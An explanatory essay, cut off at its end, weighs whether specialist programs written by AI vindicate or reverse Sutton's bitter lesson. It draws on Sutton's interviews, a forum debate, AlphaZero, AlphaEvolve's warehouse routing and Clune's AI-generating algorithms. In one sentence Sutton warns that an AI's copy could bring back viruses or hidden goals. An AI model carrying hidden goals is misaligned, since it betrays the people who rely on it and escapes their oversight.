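# Do specialist systems built by AI vindicate or reverse the bitter lesson?

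## What the bitter lesson claims, and why tools built by AI put it in question

The bitter lesson is the claim, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, that in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Richard Sutton named it in his web essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Since then, general models, which are single trained systems that can attempt many kinds of task, have learned to write working software. The main example is the large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text. These models can now produce narrow, engineered programs cheaply, and people disagree about whether this vindicates or reverses the lesson.

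Suppose a parcel firm asks a general model for a delivery scheduler, a program that takes the day's orders and vans and returns a route for each driver. The model writes a draft, runs it on last month's orders, finds where it fails and rewrites it. By evening the firm has several thousand lines of ordinary code. From then on, the scheduler plans the routes each morning on a cheap server without calling the model.

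FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that uses Gemini models, to improve its existing routing program for a warehouse in Poland with over 17,700 picking locations (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026, *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*). AlphaEvolve generated variants of the code, tested them on a representative set of 60 tours and scored them by the average distance an operator travels per pick. Penalties ruled out plans that overloaded a forklift, assigned the same box twice or took too long to compute. The winning program improved routing efficiency by 10.4% over the old one, and it now runs in production as a set of rules that warehouse staff can read and adjust. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so the figure comes from the customer and the vendor. Google has since announced that any Google Cloud customer can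 supply a baseline algorithm and a goal and have AlphaEvolve search for something better (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

Either the general model or the scheduler could count as "the AI method" here. The scheduler does the daily work, and it consists of rules about vans and time windows, the kind of rules Sutton warned researchers against writing. The model worked for only one day, but it wrote all the rules, and it could do so because it had learned using a vast amount of computation.

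### Sutton's essay

Sutton bases the lesson on a historical pattern with four steps.

1. AI researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. Over a longer period the approach reaches a plateau, and it even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

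His evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems full of facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, deep neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features their designers had chosen.

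The chess example supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million positions a second at its peak. It also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, as the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay, and many of those features came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them, which gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a pure self-play system would have lost to it in 1997. He also objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time frame. That objection seems right. Sutton describes a trend over decades, which is little help to a firm choosing a method for the next five years.

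Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But that assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton uses a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, hand-tuning has to keep ahead of a rival who adds no ideas but has four times the computation after three years and about a hundred times after ten.

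### An economic claim and a claim about knowledge

Two claims run together in the essay, and in Sutton's historical cases nothing forced him to separate them.

The bitter lesson's economic claim is that methods that turn computation into performance will overtake methods that rely on researchers' hours, because computation grows exponentially and researchers' effort does not. Sutton adds that time spent on one approach is time lost to the other, that people become attached to the approach they have worked on, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system and make it harder to scale. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him in roughly these terms that hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed.

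The other claim is about where a system's knowledge should come from. Sutton holds that the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex because the world is, and that researchers should stop looking for simple versions of them to write into machines. They should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" and leave the discovering to the system. This claim, if true, would hold even if engineers worked for free, because Sutton thinks that building in our discoveries also makes it harder to see how discovery works.

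Sutton has since taken the claim about knowledge further. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 he asked for an agent that contains "nothing specific to the world" and forms its own abstractions while it runs. He imagined a core architecture of about five pages of code. But the essay grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, and in the Sequoia Capital interview he repeated that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", though people who were fond of it have neglected learning. He said there that he wants algorithms that scale with computation "rather than scaling with human input".

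For seventy years that contrast was easy to apply. Any knowledge written into a system came from a person and took that person's time, so the economic claim and the claim about knowledge led to the same advice. When a general model writes schedulers, the two claims have to be judged separately. The model's work is AI labour, meaning engineering and research that AI models do, and the amount of it grows with computation. This weakens the economic objection to writing special rules for each domain. In the same interview, Patel asked Sutton whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once AI models that do research can supply them. Whether the claim about knowledge also weakens depends on whose knowledge the rules contain, which is much harder to determine.

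### Narrow and hand-engineered are different properties

Narrowness and hand-engineering are separate, and the history of AI has examples of each without the other. A scheduler for one parcel firm looks like a step back from general methods partly because it is narrow, but being narrow doesn't make it hand-engineered.

Search, in Sutton's sense, means trying many candidates, such as moves in a game or versions of a program, and keeping those that score best. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers using data or experience. Both are general methods because they work in almost any domain and improve with more computation. Sutton recalled in the interview with Patel that researchers once called these methods "weak" because they relied only on general principles, and called systems with built-in human knowledge "strong".

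Knowledge engineering was the strong approach. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes the knowledge engineer as someone who takes on problems that require expert knowledge, and who must acquire that knowledge, represent it in a program and use it to construct lines of reasoning. The usual product was an expert system, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines as a program that applies substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. For example, R1 configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and MYCIN worked on medical diagnosis. Expert systems are one kind of GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", a name the philosopher John Haugeland coined in 1985 for systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules that their makers wrote.

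Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists several reasons the boom in expert systems ended badly, including the expense of building and maintaining the systems, their brittleness at the edge of what the rules covered, and their inability to learn as the world changed. Most of the expense went on acquiring and representing knowledge. Cheap AI labour directly addresses that expense, but it is less clear that it reduces brittleness, unless someone sets the model to revise the rules whenever they fail.

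AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is narrow too, but nobody wrote its knowledge of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and nothing else about how to play. For a board position s, a neural network with parameters θ returns (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p assigns a probability to each move and v estimates the final result. A search procedure then explores continuations from that position, guided by p and v, and from the moves it visits most it produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Learning then changes θ so as to reduce

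l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong estimates of the result, −πᵀ log p moves the network's move probabilities towards those that the search found, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program with hand-crafted features, after four hours of training. The fully trained AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

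Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The method was general, but each network it produced was narrow. Sutton counts AlphaZero among the successes of simple general principles, so a narrow product is not evidence against his lesson.

A system can also be broad without learning. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in formal terms for use in many domains.

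| | Narrow: does one kind of task | Broad: attempts many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineered: people wrote the knowledge in** | Expert system (R1, MYCIN) | Cyc |
| **Learned: the system found the knowledge by search and learning** | AlphaZero trained on Go | Large language model |

The rows mark tendencies rather than strict categories. Deep Blue would fall between them, and a large language model learns from text that people wrote, which Sutton regards as a way of putting human knowledge in. The bitter lesson is that learned systems will beat engineered ones, given time and computation, so it applies to the rows and not the columns.

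A scheduler that a model wrote clearly goes in the narrow column. It is a specialist system, a program or small model that does one narrow job and runs without the general model that built it. Its row is harder to decide. In form it belongs with the expert systems, since anyone can open the file and read the rules. FM Logistic's new program follows rules that a good logistics engineer could have written: it starts each tour from a dense cluster of items, filters out unsuitable orders before it simulates distances, and returns orders to the pool when they would make a poor route.

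The program's origin is at least as similar to AlphaZero's, because AlphaEvolve found the rules by generating candidates and keeping what scored well. People also contributed. The firm's engineers wrote the program from which the search began, and its staff, according to the trade news site Trans.info, specified in detail the process rules and constraints that a usable answer had to respect. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton contrasts knowledge put in at design time with knowledge that a system discovers through learning. That distinction doesn't settle the matter, because all of the scheduler's knowledge went in at design time, but its designer was itself the product of learning.

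A defender of the bitter lesson could also deny that the scheduler is AI. In his notes, Nielsen objects to Sutton that people build operating systems and pocket calculators with classic symbolic techniques rather than deep learning, and he expects a defender of the essay to answer that such things aren't AI. He thinks that if "AI" covers only the tasks that hand-written programs do badly, then learned systems win by definition. It is also hard to exclude a delivery scheduler this way, since planning was a research topic in AI long before general models could write code.

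### Two readings

On the *reversal reading*, specialist systems built by AI bring back knowledge engineering. Sutton's lesson held while engineers' time was scarce and computation was plentiful, but it stops holding once AI labour makes engineering equally plentiful.

On the *vindication reading*, the general learner is still the method, and a specialist system is its output, a fixed program that records what the learner worked out and takes less compute to run than the learner needed to produce it. The rules in the scheduler then count as a result of scaling up search and learning, just as AlphaZero's skill at Go does.

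## The case that cheap AI labour brings back engineered knowledge

The reversal reading rests on an argument that Patel put to Sutton near the end of their September 2025 interview. Patel supposed that there would be millions of AI researchers after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He stated premises 1 and 2 below. The conclusion also needs premises 3 and 4, which he didn't state at first.

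1. Hand-tuning works, but it lost to general methods because the supply of researchers could not keep up with exponentially growing computation.
2. After AGI, the supply of AI researchers will grow as fast as computation.
3. AI systems will still have room to improve after AGI.
4. Hand-built solutions for particular domains will be a good way to get that improvement.

Conclusion: it may then be rational to have AI researchers work on GOFAI and other hand-built solutions.

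### Sutton's replies

Sutton first asked how the AGI in the scenario had come about, and Patel told him to suppose that general methods had produced it. "Then we're done," Sutton said. This is an objection to premise 3, that there is still something to improve. He also said that if the AGIs weren't already superhuman, any knowledge they passed on wouldn't be superhuman either.

Patel answered with the example of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could beat any human player, and its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, so skill can go well beyond the human level. That seems a good answer. Sutton's remark about superhuman knowledge is also weak, because builders can make things that outperform them. Nobody on the Deep Blue team could have beaten Kasparov in a match, but their program did. The argument doesn't strictly need AGI, since AlphaEvolve, which is not AGI, has already rewritten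 a warehouse's routing rules.

Patel later made a better version of the "then we're done" argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, where AIs practise skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that if AIs will soon learn on the job as people do, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. The same reasoning applies to hand-built tools. An AI that can pick up any job doesn't need someone to prepare it for each one. It might still use a scheduler because the scheduler is cheaper to run, but that is a much more modest reason to build one.

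Sutton next took up Patel's own example, saying that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience". He asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. This is an objection to premise 1. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, which DeepMind already had and which took little extra labour to use. If a program plays better without them, scarce labour can't be the whole reason that built-in knowledge does worse than learning from experience.

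Patel conceded the case and said he had meant only to illustrate degrees of superhuman skill. He then asked again whether adding complexity would remain "a false path" with billions or trillions of AI researchers. Sutton never answered directly.

The AlphaZero reply does weaken premise 1, but one board-game program isn't enough to settle the point. Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can play itself as often as its computer allows, and few jobs allow such easy practice. Even in chess, the purely learned approach did not keep its lead. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how Stockfish beat Leela, a program that, like AlphaZero, started from the rules alone and learned by playing at enormous scale. Stockfish's developers borrowed Leela's technique, trained a model hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model, and put it inside their own search program. Stockfish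 won because its search was more efficient, made better use of the hardware and looked further ahead.

Stockfish provides evidence for both sides. Its team won with careful engineering and a smaller model, which counts against the view that only scale matters. But the engineering most responsible for the win was in the search, and a learned model now does work that once relied on hand-written chess knowledge.

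Earlier in the interview, Sutton gave another explanation for the failure of built-in knowledge. He granted that starting from human knowledge and then adding scalable methods is not bad in principle, but said it has always been bad in practice. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the knowledge they started with. If he is right, AI labour might partly avoid the problem, because a firm can tell a model to throw away a month's worth of rules and start again, losing only some computation. But models that learned from human writing may have picked up human habits of design, so they might not avoid it.

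Finally, Patel asked whether his picture of AI research after AGI was compatible with the bitter lesson. "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" Sutton replied. He called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. He didn't dispute any of the premises, but his reply implies that Patel's picture doesn't have to be compatible with the lesson. People who cite the lesson as a law against hand-built systems can therefore no longer claim Sutton's support. But his concession doesn't help Patel much either, because it gives no evidence that hand-built systems would work.

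Sutton preferred to ask whether an AI that gets more computing power should use it to make itself more capable or to send out a copy of itself to learn something elsewhere and report back. He said he wasn't sure. His question is fairly close to Patel's, which was whether to invest in a general system or in many specialists. Sutton also warned that what the copy brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals, so a mind could destroy itself by absorbing it.

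### Was labour really the bottleneck?

Tomás B., a user of the web forum LessWrong, thought Sutton had not been interested in answering and opened a discussion there. He restated the argument in terms of labour supply, saying that if labour was the constraint, AGI could provide billions of philosophers to write rules in Lisp, the programming language traditionally associated with symbolic AI.

One participant pointed to a similar bottleneck in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent with goals, which has at most about 100 researchers. A field that small may look unpromising only because it needs far more work than so few people can do.

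Another participant liked the simplicity of the labour explanation, since it assumes nothing special about the world or minds. Sutton gives the explanation some support, because he also names the falling cost of computation as the "ultimate reason" for the lesson.

Premise 1 is partly true. Scarce labour held the old hand-built expert systems back, but so did the difficulty of putting knowledge into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. More interviewers would have produced more rules but not captured that knowledge. A model that learns from patients' records can sometimes pick it up without anyone stating it. AI labour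 would help the rule-writers only if AI models can put into words what the doctors could not.

Premise 2, that AI researchers will multiply as fast as computation, also proves less than it seems to, because AI researchers run on the same chips that train models. Let C be the total computation available, a the share of it that runs AI researchers, and k the number of researchers that one unit of computation supports. The supply of AI labour is then

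L = k · a · C

and (1 − a) · C remains for training and experiments. The amount of labour for each unit of that remaining computation is

L / ((1 − a) · C) = k · a / (1 − a)

The ratio no longer depends on C. With human researchers, L was nearly constant, so the ratio fell towards zero as computation grew. With AI researchers, it stays constant for a given a and k, and rises if models need less computation to run. Growth in computation therefore no longer weakens the case for hand-built work, but it doesn't strengthen it either. The choice depends on whether the next unit of computation is more useful for running an AI engineer that writes special rules or for training a model.

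That leaves premise 4, about which the LessWrong discussion contains three quite different claims. The strongest is that symbolic AI will return in full, with explicit rules doing what neural networks do now. A narrower claim is that explicit models work best where data are scarce. The third is that neural networks will remain central, but building them will take much more labour and involve many more special cases.

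### Counting palm trees

The main objection to a full return of symbolic AI comes from Random Developer, a commenter and former robot builder who thought Patel's argument was important to consider but did not accept it. Computers receive sounds, images and video as huge grids of numbers, and the answers to most interesting questions about them are probabilities. Random Developer argues that anything that turns those grids into probabilities will inevitably be another huge grid of numbers, too complicated for anyone to read as rules.

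Random Developer challenged anyone who thinks this unfair to write a Lisp function that takes a 4K image as a grid of coloured pixels and counts the palm trees. Such an image has about 8.3 million pixels with three colour values each, so the function receives about 25 million numbers. A rule based on green fronds will miss a palm silhouetted at sunset, and one based on trunks will miss a palm whose trunk is hidden behind a wall. The programmer also has to decide whether to count a palm pictured on a billboard.

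Everyday categories cause similar trouble even when no images are involved. The discussion included Clay Shirky's criticism of the Semantic Web, a plan to publish facts online in a form that programs could reason with. A program can verify that a declaration of love for Mary came from Joe, but it can't conclude that Joe loves her. Few of the things people say about each other are clear enough for a program to reason from safely.

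Random Developer allowed that a giant army of superintelligent programmers might manage to hand-code a chatbot, at enormous cost. But the chatbot would fail against an adversary who put it in situations its programmers had not foreseen. To notice a new kind of trick, a system needs a broad picture of the world that extends to unfamiliar cases, and the code for such a picture would again be unreadable.

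Several participants agreed that this counts against classical logic but denied that it rules out every explicit method. One suggested probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program describes how some data could have come about, including the chance events along the way, and the computer works backwards from the data to the likely causes. It can therefore treat "this is a palm tree" as 80% likely instead of true or false. ProbComp (2026), the Probabilistic Computation Project, is trying to scale up such programs much as other researchers have scaled up neural networks. Engineers write part of the code, and the system learns part from data and generates part from descriptions in ordinary language. According to the project, these programs can report what is known, what is unknown and why, and engineers can test and debug them piece by piece. These claims come from the proponents' own research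 plan, which shows that the approach is serious but not yet that it can compete.

Another participant proposed editing a trained neural network. If researchers found that it adds numbers using a jumble of rough tricks, and they knew a better set that training had missed, they could put that set in directly. The participant said this might fail because each mechanism may affect too much of the network's behaviour to be changed safely, because it may involve too many dimensions to reason about, or because ordinary training may always be cheaper.

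The more persuasive reply is that a single task involves only a small part of the world's complexity. One commenter agreed with Random Developer about how complicated the world is, but pointed out that people can often divide a task into parts that are each fairly simple. The parcel firm's scheduler, for example, receives addresses, time windows and van sizes as tidy records, so it never has to recognise anything. If a driver sends a photograph of a locked gate, a neural network can turn it into the record "gate locked", which the rules can then process.

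This reply justifies explicit code for many jobs, but not a full return to symbolic AI, because a learned model still does the recognising. As another commenter noted, GOFAI's methods are still in use. They are found in compilers, compression algorithms and control systems, where the inputs are clean. The objection still holds for perception and everyday judgement. Even with enough AI labour to write the rules, someone would have to answer one participant's question of why that labour shouldn't go into improving neural networks instead.

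### Newton's laws and scarce data

A commenter defending AI-written GOFAI began with a known weakness of large language models, which is that they learn poorly from a handful of examples. A new job or the slow physical world often provides no more than that. Very few cases are sometimes enough to confirm an explicit rule. The commenter gave the example of planetary motion, where a programmer could feed 10,000 observed positions into a neural network but would do much better to write in Newton's laws.

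The physics shows why. If r is a planet's position relative to the Sun, M the Sun's mass and G the gravitational constant, Newton's theory gives the planet's acceleration, to a close approximation, as

r″ = −G · M · r / |r|³

Once the program contains this equation, only six numbers remain unknown: three for the planet's position at some moment and three for its velocity. Each sighting from Earth supplies two angles, so three good sightings are usually enough to work out the orbit. A neural network without the equation also has to learn from the data how the planet moves, and its predictions may still be wrong for dates outside the range it was trained on.

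Sutton's views are compatible with this. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning people can supply prior knowledge about what to do, because the system can check it against the reward. Astronomers can check Newton's laws against observations of the sky in much the same way.

But this example is very favourable. Newton had long records of planetary motion, so only later users of his laws had little data. In most jobs with few examples, nobody has a compact law to build into a system, and a wrong law can do harm for a long time because there is so little data to show that it is wrong.

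The defender of AI-written GOFAI named robotics as a field where data are too scarce for the bitter lesson to apply, while Random Developer named it as the field where the lesson had sunk in. Every GOFAI technique Random Developer knew had failed at handling objects in a cluttered space, and even the simplest workable algorithms turned into a mass of linear algebra and calculus. Both could be right, because known equations describe how a robot's arm moves but not the contents of a kitchen cupboard. Random Developer was impressed by a demonstration in which Figure AI's robots put groceries away, and believed, without being sure, that a vision and language model with 8 billion parameters was directing a motor-control model with 80 million. The smaller model would count as a specialist, though it would be learned rather than engineered.

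Explicit models do win on some problems where data are scarce, but they did so before AI labour existed. A programmer can type Newton's laws in a few minutes. Cheap AI labour lets people look for such models on problems too small to justify an engineer's salary, such as predicting the behaviour of one pump in one factory.

### More labour and more special cases

One commenter predicts that machine learning itself will become more labour-intensive, based on a comparison of the price of people with the price of chips. The commenter estimates that a machine learning researcher who earns $1 million a year costs as much as about 30 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use to train and run models. After AGI, the commenter expects the equivalent of one researcher to run on substantially less hardware than that, partly because one set of chips can serve many requests at once. Companies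 could then spend labour on savings that weren't worth pursuing before. For example, a trick that takes one researcher a year to develop and saves $300,000 of computation would lose money if the researcher costs $1 million, but would be well worth developing if the researcher costs $100,000.

Rental prices allow a check on the figure of 30 chips. A year has 8,760 hours, so $1 million pays for about $114 of chip rental every hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Renting without a long contract costs more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026.

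| H100 rental | Price per hour | Chips that $1 million rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 67 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 49 |
| Nebius on demand, before October 2026 | $3.85 | 30 |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | $4.50 | 25 |

The commenter's figure is accurate enough for a rough comparison. It almost exactly matches an on-demand price, though a contract around the time of the interview would have bought more than twice as many chips. If anything, the figure understates the commenter's case at contract prices, since an AI researcher could use more than 30 chips and still cost less than a person.

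The other half of the comparison, that an AI researcher will need far less hardware, is a guess, but what companies pay for today's models suggests it is a reasonable one. SemiAnalysis reported paying an average of about $5 per million tokens (usually words or parts of words) for its own heavy use of AI. At that rate, $1 million a year buys 200 billion tokens, or more than 500 million a day, which is far more text than any researcher reads or writes. The doubt is about quality, because current models can produce that much text without matching a good researcher's judgement.

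Sutton's lesson assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, but the contract price of an H100 rose by almost 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the demand to groups of AI agents that carry out long tasks, so AI labour is helping to bid up the price of the chips it runs on. The higher price slows the growth in the supply of AI labour, contrary to the spirit of premise 2. It also makes every trick that saves computation more valuable, which strengthens the argument for special cases. Newer chips may do the same work for less, so the rise doesn't show that Sutton's long-run trend has ended.

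Some machine learning is already labour-intensive, and people do much of the work. The training environments that Patel described are one example. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes improving benchmark scores to billions of dollars as well as to larger scale and clever research. In chess, engineers' work on efficiency let Stockfish's small network beat a far larger one.

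This is the strongest of the three claims. It needs only AI labour that is cheap compared with the computation it saves, which the prices make plausible. Nobody has to write rules for recognising palm trees or find a compact law like Newton's. The claim also departs from Sutton's advice, because it means putting effort into the domain-specific improvements that he told researchers to give up. But it is a long way from the return of GOFAI that Patel asked about, since the special cases would surround a learned model and make it cheaper or more reliable without replacing it.

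## The case that the general learner is still the method

The case for vindication depends on who makes the discoveries. At the end of his essay, Sutton objects to researchers building their own discoveries into a system. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He doesn't object to a system storing discoveries it made itself. He says the search for good approximations of a complicated world should be "by our methods, not by us", but he expects a capable system to hold the approximations it finds.

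This gives defenders of the reading a short argument.

1. The bitter lesson warns against knowledge that people write into a system, and not against every system that contains knowledge.
2. A general model that writes and tests programs finds approximations by search and learning, and it gets better with more computation.
3. A specialist system is an approximation that such a model has found and stored.

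Conclusion: a specialist system built by AI is a product of the approach that Sutton recommends, even if it consists of rules.

The precedent is AlphaZero's Go network, which Sutton still counts as a success although it is a narrow and fixed store of knowledge. In their interview, Patel raised a similar point about AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which his friend Toby Ord had described as a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that MuZero's makers had not tried to build one agent for all the games. He also does not object to storing knowledge. He told Patel that digital agents could learn about the world once and pass copies of what they learned to their successors, which would be "a huge savings".

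One participant in the forum discussion of Patel's argument asked whether AlphaZero's training process was "doing" GOFAI, since it gathered information about one domain and built an expert system from it. They also asked whether an AI that learns anything specific about a field counts as using specialised knowledge. If so, every successful learner would violate the bitter lesson, which can't be what Sutton meant.

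AlphaZero's network has no explicit rules, so it clearly isn't GOFAI. The scheduler is harder to classify because it has explicit rules, but a model wrote them, so it counts as GOFAI only if a model can be the "maker" of a system in the relevant sense. To read the scheduler as vindicating the bitter lesson, one has to hold that the origin of its rules matters more than their form. Sutton's reasons support that view, because he blames the failure of built-in knowledge on the people who supply it, who have limited time and become attached to their approach.

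Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, made a similar distinction in their Sequoia Capital interview. He said that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves". An agent can correct its own simulator when a prediction fails, but it has to wait for engineers to notice the errors in one they built. Javed meant a model that the agent learns from experience, not a file of code, but his reasoning also applies to tools that an AI writes, as long as the AI keeps correcting them.

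### The compiler analogy

On the vindication reading, a specialist system is like the output of a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run directly.

1. A costly general process does the work once. The compiler analyses the whole program, and the general model spends a day drafting and testing the scheduler.
2. The result is cheap and fixed. The processor runs the instructions without the compiler, and the server plans routes without the model.
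3. When conditions change, someone runs the general process again. The programmer edits the code and recompiles it. The firm buys electric vans with a shorter range and asks the model for a new scheduler.

On the vindication reading, a folder full of routing rules is poor evidence that knowledge engineering has returned, just as thousands of processor instructions in a compiled file are poor evidence that programmers have gone back to writing them by hand. The rules may be the most convenient form for the AI's answer. According to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, engineers prefer code they can read to a neural network, even when the code performs slightly worse, because they need to debug it.

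The analogy fails over the specification, meaning the statement of what the program should do. Let s be a program in a programming language, and let ⟦s⟧(x) be the output that the rules of the language assign to s for the input x. If C(s) is the compiled version, a correct compiler guarantees that for every x

C(s)(x) = ⟦s⟧(x)

A request in English has no exact counterpart to ⟦s⟧. "Plan the routes so that parcels arrive on time" doesn't specify whether a van should skip one late delivery to keep ten others on schedule. The request r only narrows the options to a set of acceptable programs, A(r). At best, the model returns one of these programs, and its choice settles details that the firm never decided.

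*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, gives a smaller example. A programmer who asks a model to "add error handling" might want it to catch exceptions, check inputs, return error codes or keep a log, and the model may do something different each time. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that giving the request an exact meaning would turn prompting back into programming, and that some other tool would still have to check the model's work.

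This makes the third step much less safe for a scheduler than for ordinary code. *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) ("LLM" is short for large language model) points out that engineers can delete a compiled file and regenerate it without surprise. If the parcel firm deletes its scheduler and repeats its request, the new scheduler may treat late customers differently. A newer model may also interpret the same request differently. The firm therefore needs to keep its tests and its old scheduler for comparison, and the tests become a large part of the real specification.

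Searching against a score, as AlphaEvolve does, removes some of the vagueness. With FM Logistic's score, the search could determine exactly which of two programs did better on the 60 test tours. But people had to choose that score, and two programs that score equally well on those tours can behave differently on the next one. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the Kohli interview, AlphaEvolve's breakthrough came from removing templates that people had supplied and searching over entire algorithms, but the approach still needs a trustworthy evaluator for each domain.

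This probably doesn't defeat the vindication reading, since reinforcement learning also starts from a goal. Sutton told Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess, and nobody thinks that telling AlphaZero what checkmate was gave it human chess strategy. The difficulty is how much people have to specify. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a warehouse's constraints can include what its managers have learned over years.

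### Algorithms that generate AI

The idea that a general process, rather than engineers, should build AI systems is older than models that write good software. Jeff Clune set it out in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), two months after Sutton's essay appeared. He contrasted two paths to general AI. On the "manual" path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then face the enormous job of fitting them together. On the other, an AI-generating algorithm would learn both the building blocks and how to combine them.

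Clune sees a pattern in the history of machine learning. Researchers first program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some parts and let the system learn how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and computation, they let the system learn everything, and the fully learned version often works better. Computer vision went through all three stages, and Clune expects the design of learning systems to do the same. When he wrote, an algorithm had found the architecture of the network that performed best on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

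His proposal has three parts, which he calls pillars: algorithms that search for network architectures, algorithms that learn how to learn, and algorithms that generate the environments in which a system trains. One of his examples of the second is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. In its simplest version, with one step of learning, it looks for starting weights θ that minimise

E_T [ L_T( θ − α ∇L_T(θ) ) ]

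Here L_T is the error on a task T, α is the size of the learning step, and E_T is the average over many tasks. The expression inside the round brackets is the network after one step of learning on task T. The outer process therefore searches for a starting point from which the network learns new tasks quickly. This search takes a lot of computation, but each new task then needs little further learning. Clune's main evidence that such a process can produce general intelligence is evolution, an unintelligent process that produced brains able to learn within a lifetime.

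Clune's argument partly supports the vindication reading. He expects search to produce a complex machine with many different modules, much as evolution did, so he doesn't treat complexity as a sign that people engineered the product. But he wants a simple process to produce a general mind, while the parcel firm has a general model produce a narrow program.

The scheduler most closely resembles what his paper calls the target-task approach, which generates training for a task chosen in advance. He thinks this could be useful when the system has only a little left to learn, but he doubts it will work for very ambitious goals, because the path to them rarely looks like steady progress. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. If he is right, models should be good at building specialist systems for modest jobs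 with a clear measure of success, but would find it much harder to invent a new kind of learner.

Clune cites Sutton in support of his approach but concedes that the manual path will probably produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. Much of the machinery is still manual. Attention, a central mechanism of today's large language models, is on his list of building blocks that researchers have introduced one by one. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk on AI research agents by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. The agents can propose a way to speed up a piece of code, run the experiment and try again, but over long periods they level off while human researchers keep improving. That is a problem for premise 2, which needs a builder that keeps improving as it gets more computation.

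### Design time and run time

Sutton distinguishes knowledge put in at design time from knowledge gained at run time, while the system operates, and this gives a further test. In his MIT lecture, as The Tech reports, he granted that designers can build in domain knowledge but said they should also be proud of what the agent achieves by itself at run time. The agent has to become more complex as it runs, because no designer can anticipate the part of the world it will meet.

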